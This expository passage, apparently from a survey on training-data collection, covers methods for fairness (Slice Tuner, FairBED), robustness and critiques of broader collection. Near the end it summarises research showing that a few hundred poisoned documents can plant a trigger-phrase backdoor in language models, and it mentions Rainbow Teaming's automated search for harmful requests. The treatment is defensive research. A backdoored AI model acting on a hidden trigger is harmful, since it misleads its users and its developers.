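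In their toy example, two groups of equal size have losses of 5 and 3. The overall loss is 4, so each group is 1 away from it and unfairness is 1. The second group's learning curve is nearly flat, so the collector buys data only for the first, whose loss falls to 2. The first group now makes up more of the dataset, and the overall loss is 2.4. The groups' losses differ from it by 0.4 and 0.6, so unfairness falls to 0.5. The second group's loss is still 3, but it is now the higher of the two.

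To plan purchases in general, Slice Tuner fits a curve of the form b × n^(−a) to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples from that group. If L_g is the loss that the curve predicts for group g after the purchases, the program chooses the purchases that minimise

(sum of L_g over all groups) + λ × (sum of max(0, L_g / A − 1) over all groups),

with the total cost equal to the budget. A is the average loss before the purchases. The second sum penalises each group whose predicted loss is above that average and ignores the rest. The collector sets λ to decide how much fairness should count relative to total loss.

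This problem is convex because each extra example is assumed to help less than the one before. A search therefore can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest, and standard software can solve the problem. If λ is zero, the solution divides the money so that the last dollar spent on each group that receives new data would reduce the loss by the same amount. Rolf and colleagues used the same balancing principle.

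The collector also has to estimate the curves from the data already available. Slice Tuner trains models on ten samples of different sizes, each of which takes the same percentage of every group, and measures the loss on each group separately. With ten groups and five rounds of purchases, this requires about 50 models. Varying the size of one group at a time while leaving the others complete would require 500. In one test, sampling all the groups at once cut the running time from 20,275 seconds to 1,847, with similar results.

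Data collected for one group can affect the others, which this shortcut does not account for. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men to a set of face images, the loss fell for white women but rose for most other groups. Slice Tuner therefore collects data in stages and updates the curves after each one. It limits how much a single stage can change the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest group divided by that of the smallest.

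Suppose two groups have 10 examples each, and the plan is to add 10 to the first and 40 to the second. This would give them 20 and 50 examples, raising the ratio of their sizes from 1 to 2.5. If the ratio can change by at most 1, Slice Tuner collects only half of the planned examples, which gives 15 and 30 and a ratio of 2. It then estimates the learning curves again before allocating the rest of the budget.

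### How well Slice Tuner worked

Tae and Whang compared Slice Tuner with collecting the same number of examples for each group and with collecting enough to make the groups equal in size. In their first experiment, the groups started out equal in size, so both rules gave the same result. The budget was 3,000 examples, or 300 for the Adult census data.

| Data | Loss before | Loss, simple rules | Loss, Slice Tuner | Unfairness before | Unfairness, simple rules | Unfairness, Slice Tuner |
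|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothes | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Pictures of clothes and digits | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Faces | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Adult census | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

Slice Tuner did better than the simple rules on every measure. It reduced unfairness by 39% on the clothes data, about twice as much as the simple rules did, and by 9% on the Adult data, compared with 4%. Most of the improvement in loss came from having more data, and the choice of groups added a little.

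The simple rules have different weaknesses when groups start at different sizes. In one version of the clothes task, the model performed badly on a large group and well on a small one. Making the groups equal in size wasted money on the small group and left unfairness at 0.200, compared with 0.177 for buying the same amount of data for each group and 0.157 for Slice Tuner. When many groups already had low losses, buying equal amounts did worst, at 0.226, and Slice Tuner again did best, at 0.168.

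Giving fairness more weight sometimes raised the total loss. As λ rose from 0 to 10 on the clothes task, unfairness fell from 0.160 to 0.112 while the loss rose from 0.284 to 0.317. At λ = 10, five of the ten types of clothing received no new pictures. On the Adult data, changing λ barely affected either measure, probably because the groups' curves differed little.

Tae and Whang bought the face pictures from crowd workers, paying four cents for each picture the workers found on the web of a person from a requested group. They then removed duplicates and obvious mistakes. Workers took an average of 68 seconds to find a picture of a Black man and 105 seconds to find one of an Indian woman, so Slice Tuner used a cost about 1.5 times as high for pictures of Indian women.

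When each type of clothing started with only 30 training pictures, Slice Tuner's curves were unreliable, but the method still reduced unfairness from 0.317 to 0.259, whereas both simple rules reduced it only to 0.302. Slice Tuner needs the curves only to identify which groups are likely to benefit more than others.

However, measuring the losses required a separate validation set, for which Tae and Whang used 500 examples per group. In several of their experiments, the groups began with only 150 to 400 training examples each. A collector with 500 spare labelled examples from a scarce group might prefer to train on many of them, and one without that many could not measure the group's loss as precisely.

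The optimisation finds the best purchases for the estimated curves, but it does not guarantee the resulting errors. Someone must also define non-overlapping groups in advance. Slice Tuner could therefore handle rural women as one of four groups, but it could not treat women and rural residents as two groups, because some people belong to both. A coverage search beforehand could identify combinations that deserve their own group.

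### Choosing what to label or measure

A collector with plenty of unlabelled records may want to choose which to label instead of buying more. Fair active learning, which Niss and colleagues trace to Hadis Anahideh and colleagues, picks the next record to label by weighing a chosen fairness measure alongside accuracy. Hedman and colleagues point out that such methods usually require either each person's group before labelling or a separate validation set that records it.

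Hedman and colleagues' own method, FairBED, assumes that a person's group becomes known only when the record is labelled, as in a survey that asks about demographics along with everything else. It scores each possible observation, or plan for making observations, by

expected information about the target − β × expected unwanted information.

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The unwanted information can be about the sensitive attribute, a link between that attribute and the target, or both. If every option scores below zero, the collector can stop, because the fairness penalty outweighs the useful information the data would add.

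One FairBED experiment reduced unwanted information by changing what was measured, without altering the readings. The task was to find a hidden signal source's position along one axis without learning how that position is linked to its position along the other. Ordinary sensors respond to distance, so they reveal something about both positions. FairBED could choose directional sensors and point them along the axis of interest. With the penalty on both kinds of unwanted information at its highest setting, the measured link was 96% weaker than under standard experimental design.

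People's records are harder to separate in this way. In a census task, models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Hedman and colleagues used each method to choose 400 people to label, then trained models on the labeled data. The table shows how much a prediction changed, on average, when they switched the sex given to a model, and how accurately another model could predict a person's sex from the remaining information.

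| How the 400 people were chosen | Accuracy on income | Change when sex is switched | Accuracy in guessing sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9% | 5.9 points | 75.4% |
| For information about income only | 83.8% | 7.3 points | 75.8% |
| FairBED, penalising the link, β = 1 | 80.1% | 4.2 points | 71.9% |
| FairBED, penalising the link, β = 10 | 74.1% | 3.3 points | 68.0% |
| FairBED, penalising both, β = 10 | 66.6% | 2.5 points | 62.0% |

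Half the people in the data were high earners, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a drop to 66.6% accuracy is large. Labelling fewer people at random would also make the model less accurate and teach it less about sex, so Hedman and colleagues compared methods at the same accuracy. In that comparison, penalising the link reduced the effect of switching sex by up to 26% on this task, and by up to 33% on predicting which students would graduate.

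FairBED's guarantee applies to the link between the sensitive attribute and the target. If the collected data show no such link, then under the model's assumptions the best prediction is the same for two people with the same permitted inputs, whatever their groups. Average predictions may still differ between groups if their inputs differ, and error rates may differ too.

This goal can conflict with the other methods in this section. If a disease causes different symptoms in men and women, doctors need a model that has learned the difference. Slice Tuner would collect more records of women if that were expected to reduce the model's errors for them. With sex as the sensitive attribute, FairBED could avoid the records that would show why the model makes those errors.

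## Collecting data for robustness: new conditions, hard cases and untrusted sources

The methods for choosing groups require someone to name the groups and count their members. But robustness often depends on details that nobody recorded, such as the background in a photo of an animal. Collectors can prepare for this by varying the conditions, looking for cases the current model gets wrong, and checking where their data come from.

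### How a background becomes a clue

People mostly photograph cows on grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-recognition service a picture of a cow on an Alpine pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with 99% confidence. For a picture of a cow on a beach, the service's five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

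Suppose a collector has 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A model that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel is right about 950 of the 1,000 photographs. Training may well produce a model that relies on this spurious correlation, because grass is easy to detect and only 50 photographs are exceptions. On a farm by the sea where all the cows stand on sand, that model would mislabel every cow.

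All the labels in this dataset are correct, and the background rule would also score about 95% on a test set split off from the same photographs, so neither checking the labels nor running that test would reveal the problem. Collecting four times as many photographs from the same places would not change that score. But if the collector photographs each animal equally often on grass and on sand, the background rule is right only half the time, and the model has to use the animal itself.

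The 50 exceptions are disproportionately important because they are the only photographs that distinguish a rule about animals from a rule about backgrounds. Group distributionally robust optimisation can give them more weight, but it would have no exceptions to reweight if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand.

### Varying places, devices and times

Beery and colleagues tested how much less accurately a model identifies animals at sites it wasn't trained on. They used 57,868 pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained the model on ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and on pictures from nine new ones. It misclassified 19% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

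Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% at sites seen in training and 20% at new sites. Because a gap remained, the background was probably not its only cause. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differed from site to site.

Adding more pictures from the same sites raised accuracy at new sites only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training sites to ten made no clear difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would make one.

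Experiments with robots support that expectation. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) used demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, which people recorded with a hand-held gripper in 32 places, about 120 times in each. The robots did better in unfamiliar places as the number of training places grew, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Using all the demonstrations from each place instead of half made almost no difference. For two other tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for the robots to succeed about 90% of the time in eight new places with unfamiliar objects.

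*EgoVerse* (2026), which used recordings of people doing everyday tasks, also found that adding scenes was the most reliable way to improve predictions for scenes recorded by other laboratories. However, it measured error as the distance between predicted and real movements, and in the 2024 robot experiments this kind of error often did not correspond to how well a robot performed.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. But adding more varied data does not always help. The paper also notes that the developers of the robot model OpenVLA improved it by removing a large dataset.

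Even a large number of collection sites can be too alike to prepare a model for new places. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% on African pictures to 16.2% on American ones. The African collection covers 225 camera sites, all in one small part of the savanna. Differences in species, as well as scenery, may explain part of the fall, since the two collections may not contain the same animals.

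Time is another condition to sample. When Beery and colleagues split their data into training and test sets at a single date, the test became harder because plants and animal populations changed with the seasons, so they alternated training and test days instead.

Sampling more conditions breaks a correlation only if each condition appears with each label. If a new clinic supplies only pictures of sick patients, a model can learn to predict sickness from features of the clinic's camera, a spurious correlation that was not in the smaller dataset.

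### Varying conditions in a simulator

A simulator lets a developer set the conditions directly. To generate a wide range of realistic data, Whang and colleagues recommend domain randomisation, in which the developer varies the simulator's parameters from one example to the next. For a robot that picks up cups, these might include the brightness and direction of the light, the colour of the table, the position of the camera and the weight of the cup. The developer chooses a range for each parameter. The program then draws a random value from each range and builds the scene. Because the program placed the cup, it can also record the right answer.

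The table's colour then has no consistent relation to the cup's position, so relying on it does not help the model. If the ranges are wide enough, the model may treat a real kitchen as one more variation. However, varying the table's colour does not prepare a robot for a wet table.

*RoboCasa365* (2026) describes a more realistic set of variations, with 50 kitchen floor plans modelled on homes for sale or rent across the United States. Its simulator can combine any floor plan with any style of appliances, fittings and surfaces. *GigaBrain-0* (2025) instead used world models, programs that learn to generate realistic scenes, because robots in real use mostly record the same few places.

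Robustness can improve slowly as training environments are added. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), robots' success rate on tasks seen from a changed camera angle rose from 27% to 43% as the number of training environments grew from 100 to 10,000, or roughly eight points for each tenfold increase. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 to 20 altered versions of each scene raised the success rate from 38% to 48%.

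### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP is the best-studied case of a model whose robustness seems to come from its data. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 after training it on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP's accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test images than on the original ones, half the drop of typical image models of the time.

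Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons:

- the number of training pictures
- the mix of training pictures
- the use of text in training
- the use of text prompts when classifying
- the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for placing matching items close together

Since more accurate models usually do better on new pictures too, they compared models by effective robustness:

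accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score.

If ImageNet-trained models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the new pictures, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new pictures has an effective robustness of 6 points.

To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

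They then reversed the test by keeping a varied set of pictures and removing most of the text. Their source was nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, on which CLIP did show improved robustness. They trained a model on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

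In more than a hundred experiments, changing the prompts produced no real gain in robustness, and models trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses were no more robust than others. Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size as the cause by showing that models trained on random subsets of a dataset are less accurate but have the same effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the mix of training pictures explained almost all of the robustness. They attributed this effect to diversity, but they could not tell which property of the mix mattered because they had compared whole datasets that differ in many ways.

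CLIP may do well on sketches because its web training data contains pictures very similar to the test pictures. To test this, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed 8.3 million pictures from a training set of about 200 million, so that no remaining picture was closer to a test sketch than the closest picture in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score would have reached about 14%, so the very similar pictures explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

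However, a training set without close matches to the test sketches may still contain millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures remained after the earlier filtering. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a program to separate photographs from artwork, and then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table shows accuracy on test sets they cleaned in the same way.

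| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random mix from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on artwork when its training data contained only photographs. This model was still as robust as the others on unusual photographs, such as those of objects seen from odd angles. Training on varied photographs therefore prepared it for new kinds of photograph but much less for artwork.

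Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the mix of styles more closely while keeping the size of the dataset comparable. When the training pictures were almost all photographs, CLIP classified 19.5% of the test sketches correctly. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Including sketches of the tested objects as well raised it to 44.3%.

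They also found that adding sketches of other objects, but not of the tested ones, to the varied training set gave an accuracy of 28.1% on the tested objects, slightly lower than with no sketches. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. When Kempf and colleagues instead added sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A collector who samples a new condition unevenly can thus create the kind of false clue that varied sampling is supposed to remove.

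Researchers also disagree about how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models did markedly worse on the unusual pictures, and the dataset's creators took this as evidence that the models use the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) disputes that explanation, because a gap in performance remained after the pictures were cropped and their backgrounds replaced with grey. The animals in the unusual pictures may be harder to recognise for other reasons. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses a better-controlled design, placing each of 33 kinds of object against the same set of generated backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert.

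### Cases written to fool the model

A collector can also use a model's mistakes to decide what to add. In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, seeing its response to each one. The collector then trains a new model on these examples, hoping that it will rely less on superficial patterns.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this hope in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They gave crowd workers short Wikipedia passages and asked them to write five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. They randomly assigned workers either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA. Everyone received the same basic pay, and those trying to fool a model earned a 15-cent bonus for each success. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced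 more than 150,000 questions.

For the comparison with BERT, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another contained a random selection of all the questions workers had written to fool it, successful or not, and the last contained ordinary questions. For any given passage, all three sets had the same number of questions. The next table shows how often a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

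| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa, from earlier research | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP, which often requires arithmetic | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| Biomedical articles | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| News articles | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Trivia | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

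Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, whose creators had also asked workers to defeat a model. On most data from other sources, training on ordinary questions worked better. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

A likely reason is that the bonus changed what people asked. In the held-out sets for the BERT comparison, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Workers probably noticed that the model was good at dates and stopped asking about them. Some wrote puzzles instead, such as asking for the number one less than the largest number in the passage. The new training set covered the model's weaknesses but had fewer of the questions that people normally ask.

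This also explains why the successful questions alone did worse than all the attempts, which were closer to ordinary questions. Adding any of the three sets to 23,100 existing questions reduced the disadvantage of the adversarial questions but did not remove it everywhere. A collector should therefore add hard cases to ordinary data rather than replace ordinary data with them.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking workers to edit existing questions instead of writing new ones. In earlier work, some of them asked people to change a document just enough to reverse its correct label, for instance by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. Most of the words then appear with both labels, so an actor's name no longer predicts the label. Models trained on such pairs did better on data from other sources.

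Collecting adversarial examples over many rounds may also help. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of examples for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On a test set written by experts, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary ones. However, the examples all concerned a small set of paragraphs, so the result is weaker evidence about data from other sources.

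Developers of chatbots now use similar methods to find requests that draw harmful answers, and a language model can write many of these requests. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) generated a varied set of such requests and trained a chatbot to refuse them. The chatbot then resisted most requests of the same kind without losing general ability. After this one round of training, a new search still found requests that drew harmful answers, though fewer than before.

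### Data from sources nobody controls

Crowd workers may be careless, but a collector at least knows which worker wrote what. On the open web, the collector often has no such record, which makes poisoning easier. A larger dataset would make poisoning harder if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, since a dataset 20 times as large would then require 20 times as many poisoned documents.

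Experiments that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 contradict this. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents, a few hundred, was enough for language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The experiments tested a simple fault that made a model produce meaningless text in response to a particular phrase. More complicated behaviour or much larger models might require more poisoned documents, but the results show that a collector cannot rely on the size of a dataset for protection.

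Provenance records are one defence. For each item, the collector notes where and when it was obtained and what anyone has done to it since, along with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The hash lets later users confirm that they have the same file the first collector saw, which matters because many web datasets are lists of links, and the material behind a link can change or disappear. When Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues downloaded one dataset of about 400 million pictures, they could obtain only 377 million. If a source turns out to be malicious, the records also show which items to remove before retraining, but they cannot show whether the material was trustworthy when it was collected.

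Checks on the sources address that problem. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers review about a fifth of the questions, and they discarded everything a person had written if at least 20% of that person's reviewed questions were wrong. Someone collecting data from the web can review a sample from each site in the same way, prefer publishers with a known editorial process, and limit how much any one site contributes. Such limits work less well if one person can publish under many names.

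Sanitisation examines the content itself. Whang and colleagues use the term for research on defending training data against poisoning. A program might flag examples that are very unlike the rest, or whose labels differ from those of similar examples, and send them to a person for review. Poisoned items are so rare that even an accurate filter can discard far more good data than bad. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of the harmless ones. It would miss two or three poisoned documents and discard about a million good ones.

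Those million may not be a random sample. A filter that looks for unusual text could remove much of a dataset's text in a rare dialect, just as a filter for unusual pictures could remove the few cows on sand. That would also leave few examples of some kinds of input, which Asudeh and colleagues note gives attackers more opportunity to construct inputs that the finished model will misclassify. A collector can reduce the damage by checking which groups and sources lose the most data and having people review rejected examples from the rare ones. Whang and colleagues add that no cleaning is certain to find every problem, so developers may also need training methods that tolerate some bad data.

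### Changes that no collector can sample

A varied and carefully checked dataset may still not prepare a model for a particular change. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, even the most diverse training sets did not prepare CLIP for quick, crude doodles of unfamiliar objects. CLIP's internal calculations for doodles had little in common with those for other styles, so what it had learned from paintings and clip art did not carry over. The number of styles in the dataset was not enough to predict this with certainty.

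Kaushik and colleagues point out that learning a classifier robust to distribution shift is impossible without further assumptions. Researchers usually assume that each input has one right answer, which is the same everywhere. This is reasonable for recognizing cows in pictures, since a cow on sand is still a cow, so pictures from more places can help. It is less reasonable for diagnosing disease from symptoms, because a fever and a cough may most often mean influenza in one winter and a new disease in the next. Records from before the new disease cannot contain the new pattern, however many hospitals they come from, so a hospital has to keep collecting and checking diagnoses after it starts to use the model.

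## The case that broader collection is the wrong remedy

The collection methods described so far assume that a model would make the right predictions if it had the right examples. Rolf and colleagues explicitly assume that the learning task is well specified and that measured performance is meaningful for every group. Critics of broader collection think these assumptions often fail. They also object to how collectors obtain data about badly served groups, and to who bears the burden.

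### When the label measures the wrong thing

A label often stands in for something that nobody can record directly. A hospital may want to know how much care each patient needs, but its records contain bills and diagnoses instead. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Rolf and colleagues favour collecting data by group, but they accept a point from Jacobs and Wallach's 2019 work on measurement. If a system fails some people because its measurements are not valid, more thorough data collection alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

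The standard example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra support. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health-care costs instead of illness, and because of unequal access to care, the health-care system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

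More data would not have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $700 on each condition of a Black patient. It offers extra support to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000. A White patient then qualifies with seven conditions and a Black patient with ten. Four times as many records of Black patients would let the model estimate the $700 more precisely, but Black patients would still need three more conditions than White patients to qualify.

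Methods that collect data for the worst-served group would also miss the problem. The algorithm in the real case predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), so Slice Tuner, which buys data where it predicts a group's loss will fall, would have found no gap to close. Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem either, since every recorded cost could be correct.

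Supporters of broader collection can reply that the fix also came from data, though of another kind. Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed them on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The researchers and the manufacturer tried other prediction targets together, and one that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

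Comparing prediction targets does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method based on how readily a model learns each group's labels. The paper uses a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, labelled with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in turn. It reports that samples of this size were enough to identify the least biased target. But the method can only compare labels that someone has recorded, and someone must first suspect that the current label is biased.

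### When more information makes predictions worse

If a group's errors come from noise, recording more about each person can reduce them. But if the label is faulty, the extra information can make predictions of the true outcome worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) studied models that predict arrests when judges care about crime. They showed that adding a person's neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse.

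Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and for a fifth in another. Two people have two past arrests each. The one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed about 4 offences, and the other about 10. If the behaviour of both then moves halfway towards an average of 6 offences, the first will commit 5 more and the second 8 more. Their expected arrests are

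5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for the first person, and 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 for the second.

A model given their neighbourhoods correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads this as a forecast of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model given only their arrest records would rate them equally, which is also wrong, but less so.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general rule for models whose prediction changes in proportion to the added feature. Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the label, X what the model already knows and Z the new feature. Leaving out Z gives better predictions of Y when

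Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average.

In the example, among people with the same arrest record, those who live in the heavily policed neighbourhood tend to have more future arrests but commit less future crime.

A developer can calculate the second covariance from the data but usually not the first, because nobody records the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but they had to simulate who went on to offend. Which model performed better depended on the link they assumed between neighbourhood and crime, so more arrest records could not have shown which one was better.

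The result does not support discarding information in general. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information usually helps if the label differs from the truth only by independent random errors. A new source can also sometimes reveal the true outcome. They cite researchers who used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding, and found that police ticketed at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped. That is a good argument for collecting a different kind of data, although tracking phones obviously intrudes on privacy.

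### Accurate records of an unjust past

A label can measure exactly what it should and still reflect past injustice. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, that datasets can encode historical discrimination, which a model then absorbs.

In the earlier lending example, half of group A would repay a loan but only a fifth of group B would. Suppose this is because employers long kept people in group B out of well-paid work. A perfectly accurate lender would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Balancing the dataset would only give the lender a better estimate of group B's 20% repayment rate. If people in group B then cannot borrow to pay for job training or start a business, the records from the next ten years may look much the same.

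Decisions based on accurate data can still be unlawful. Leslie and colleagues explain that in indirect discrimination, a rule that looks neutral puts members of a protected group at an unfair disadvantage. Their example is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which excludes people of other nationalities however fluent they are. An employer with perfect records of every applicant's first language could still discriminate by using them.

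Whether an accurate prediction does harm depends partly on how it is used. A hospital that correctly predicts which patients are sickest can send more help to people whose health has suffered from past neglect. A lender that predicts someone will struggle to repay might refuse the loan or offer a smaller one with lower payments.

Collection can also fill one gap in the record. A lender normally learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it lacks repayment data on the applicants it refused, where its judgement most needs checking. It could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and see how many repay, though some would default. The results would show whether the model has been underestimating group B. But if B's low repayment rate is real and comes from low wages, the results would only confirm it, and the lender would still have to decide what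 it owes to people whom others treated unfairly.

### What a head count leaves out

Collecting data by group requires sorting people into groups. Researchers who take pictures of people from the web usually lack the subjects' own descriptions of themselves, so they guess race and gender from appearance. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) warns that such guesses can entrench stereotypes, cause distress when they are wrong and undermine any analysis that relies on them. A dataset balanced by guessed race may not be balanced by the race people would report.

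Asking people directly helps, but finer categories soon produce tiny groups. Xiang and colleagues' dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), records self-reported pronouns, ancestry from 20 parts of the world, five age groups and six skin tones. It contains 1,234 combinations of these attributes, with a median of nine images each. In a group of nine images, one mistake changes the measured error rate by 11 percentage points. The main participants contributed about six images each, so nine images may show only two people.

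Even a perfect count of the examples from each group would not capture everything that people mean by representation, and Rolf and colleagues call the number of examples "an imperfect proxy" for it. A city could train a surveillance system on equal numbers of photographs from every community without giving any of them a say in whether to install it. Better recognition might also leave some communities worse off.

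Even so, coarse categories have exposed serious failures. In 2018, *Gender Shades* tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and compared its accuracy by gender and skin type. The companies then collected more data for the groups their products served badly, which reduced errors for those groups and, as Rolf and colleagues report, often raised overall accuracy too.

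### Who bears the burden of collection

A company that knows its software fails on certain faces has a reason to seek out more images of similar faces. Paullada and colleagues, whom Rolf and colleagues cite on this point, warned that targeted collection can subject people to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. The people exposed to these risks belong to the groups that the new data should help.

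The history of face and body datasets strongly supports the critics. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets that researchers have used to test image models for fairness. Most consisted of pictures taken from the internet, either directly or through other datasets. The creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them, usually without stating why, amid growing criticism of collecting people's pictures this way. Even after a dataset is withdrawn, modified copies keep circulating.

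Only four of the datasets mentioned consent. In one of these, Dollar Street, people agreed to take part, but the stated purposes did not include AI development. Many dataset builders have relied on Creative Commons licences, under which photographers let others reuse their work. Such a licence covers the photographer's copyright, but the person in the picture may never have heard of it.

More detailed records also make people easier to identify. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) reviews evidence that privacy risks grow as data become more fine-grained and as collectors link more sources. But collectors need that detail to find gaps in coverage. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, adding age revealed that only four were rural women over 60, and a neighbour might need little more information to recognise one of them.

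These objections leave developers in a difficult position. Xiang and colleagues list the options for checking an image model for bias: a detailed public dataset with legal or ethical risks, a limited dataset collected with consent, a private dataset that outsiders cannot inspect, a withdrawn dataset that still circulates, or no check at all. Refusing to collect data spares people the burden of taking part, but they may still be affected by a model that nobody tested on people like them.

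### Collecting with consent

FHIBE is the most thorough attempt so far to answer the objections about consent and pay. Sony AI released it in November 2025, with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Outside companies recruited the participants, who could submit pictures they already had of themselves. As a result, the images show a wide range of clothes, settings and weather, and were taken with 785 camera models.

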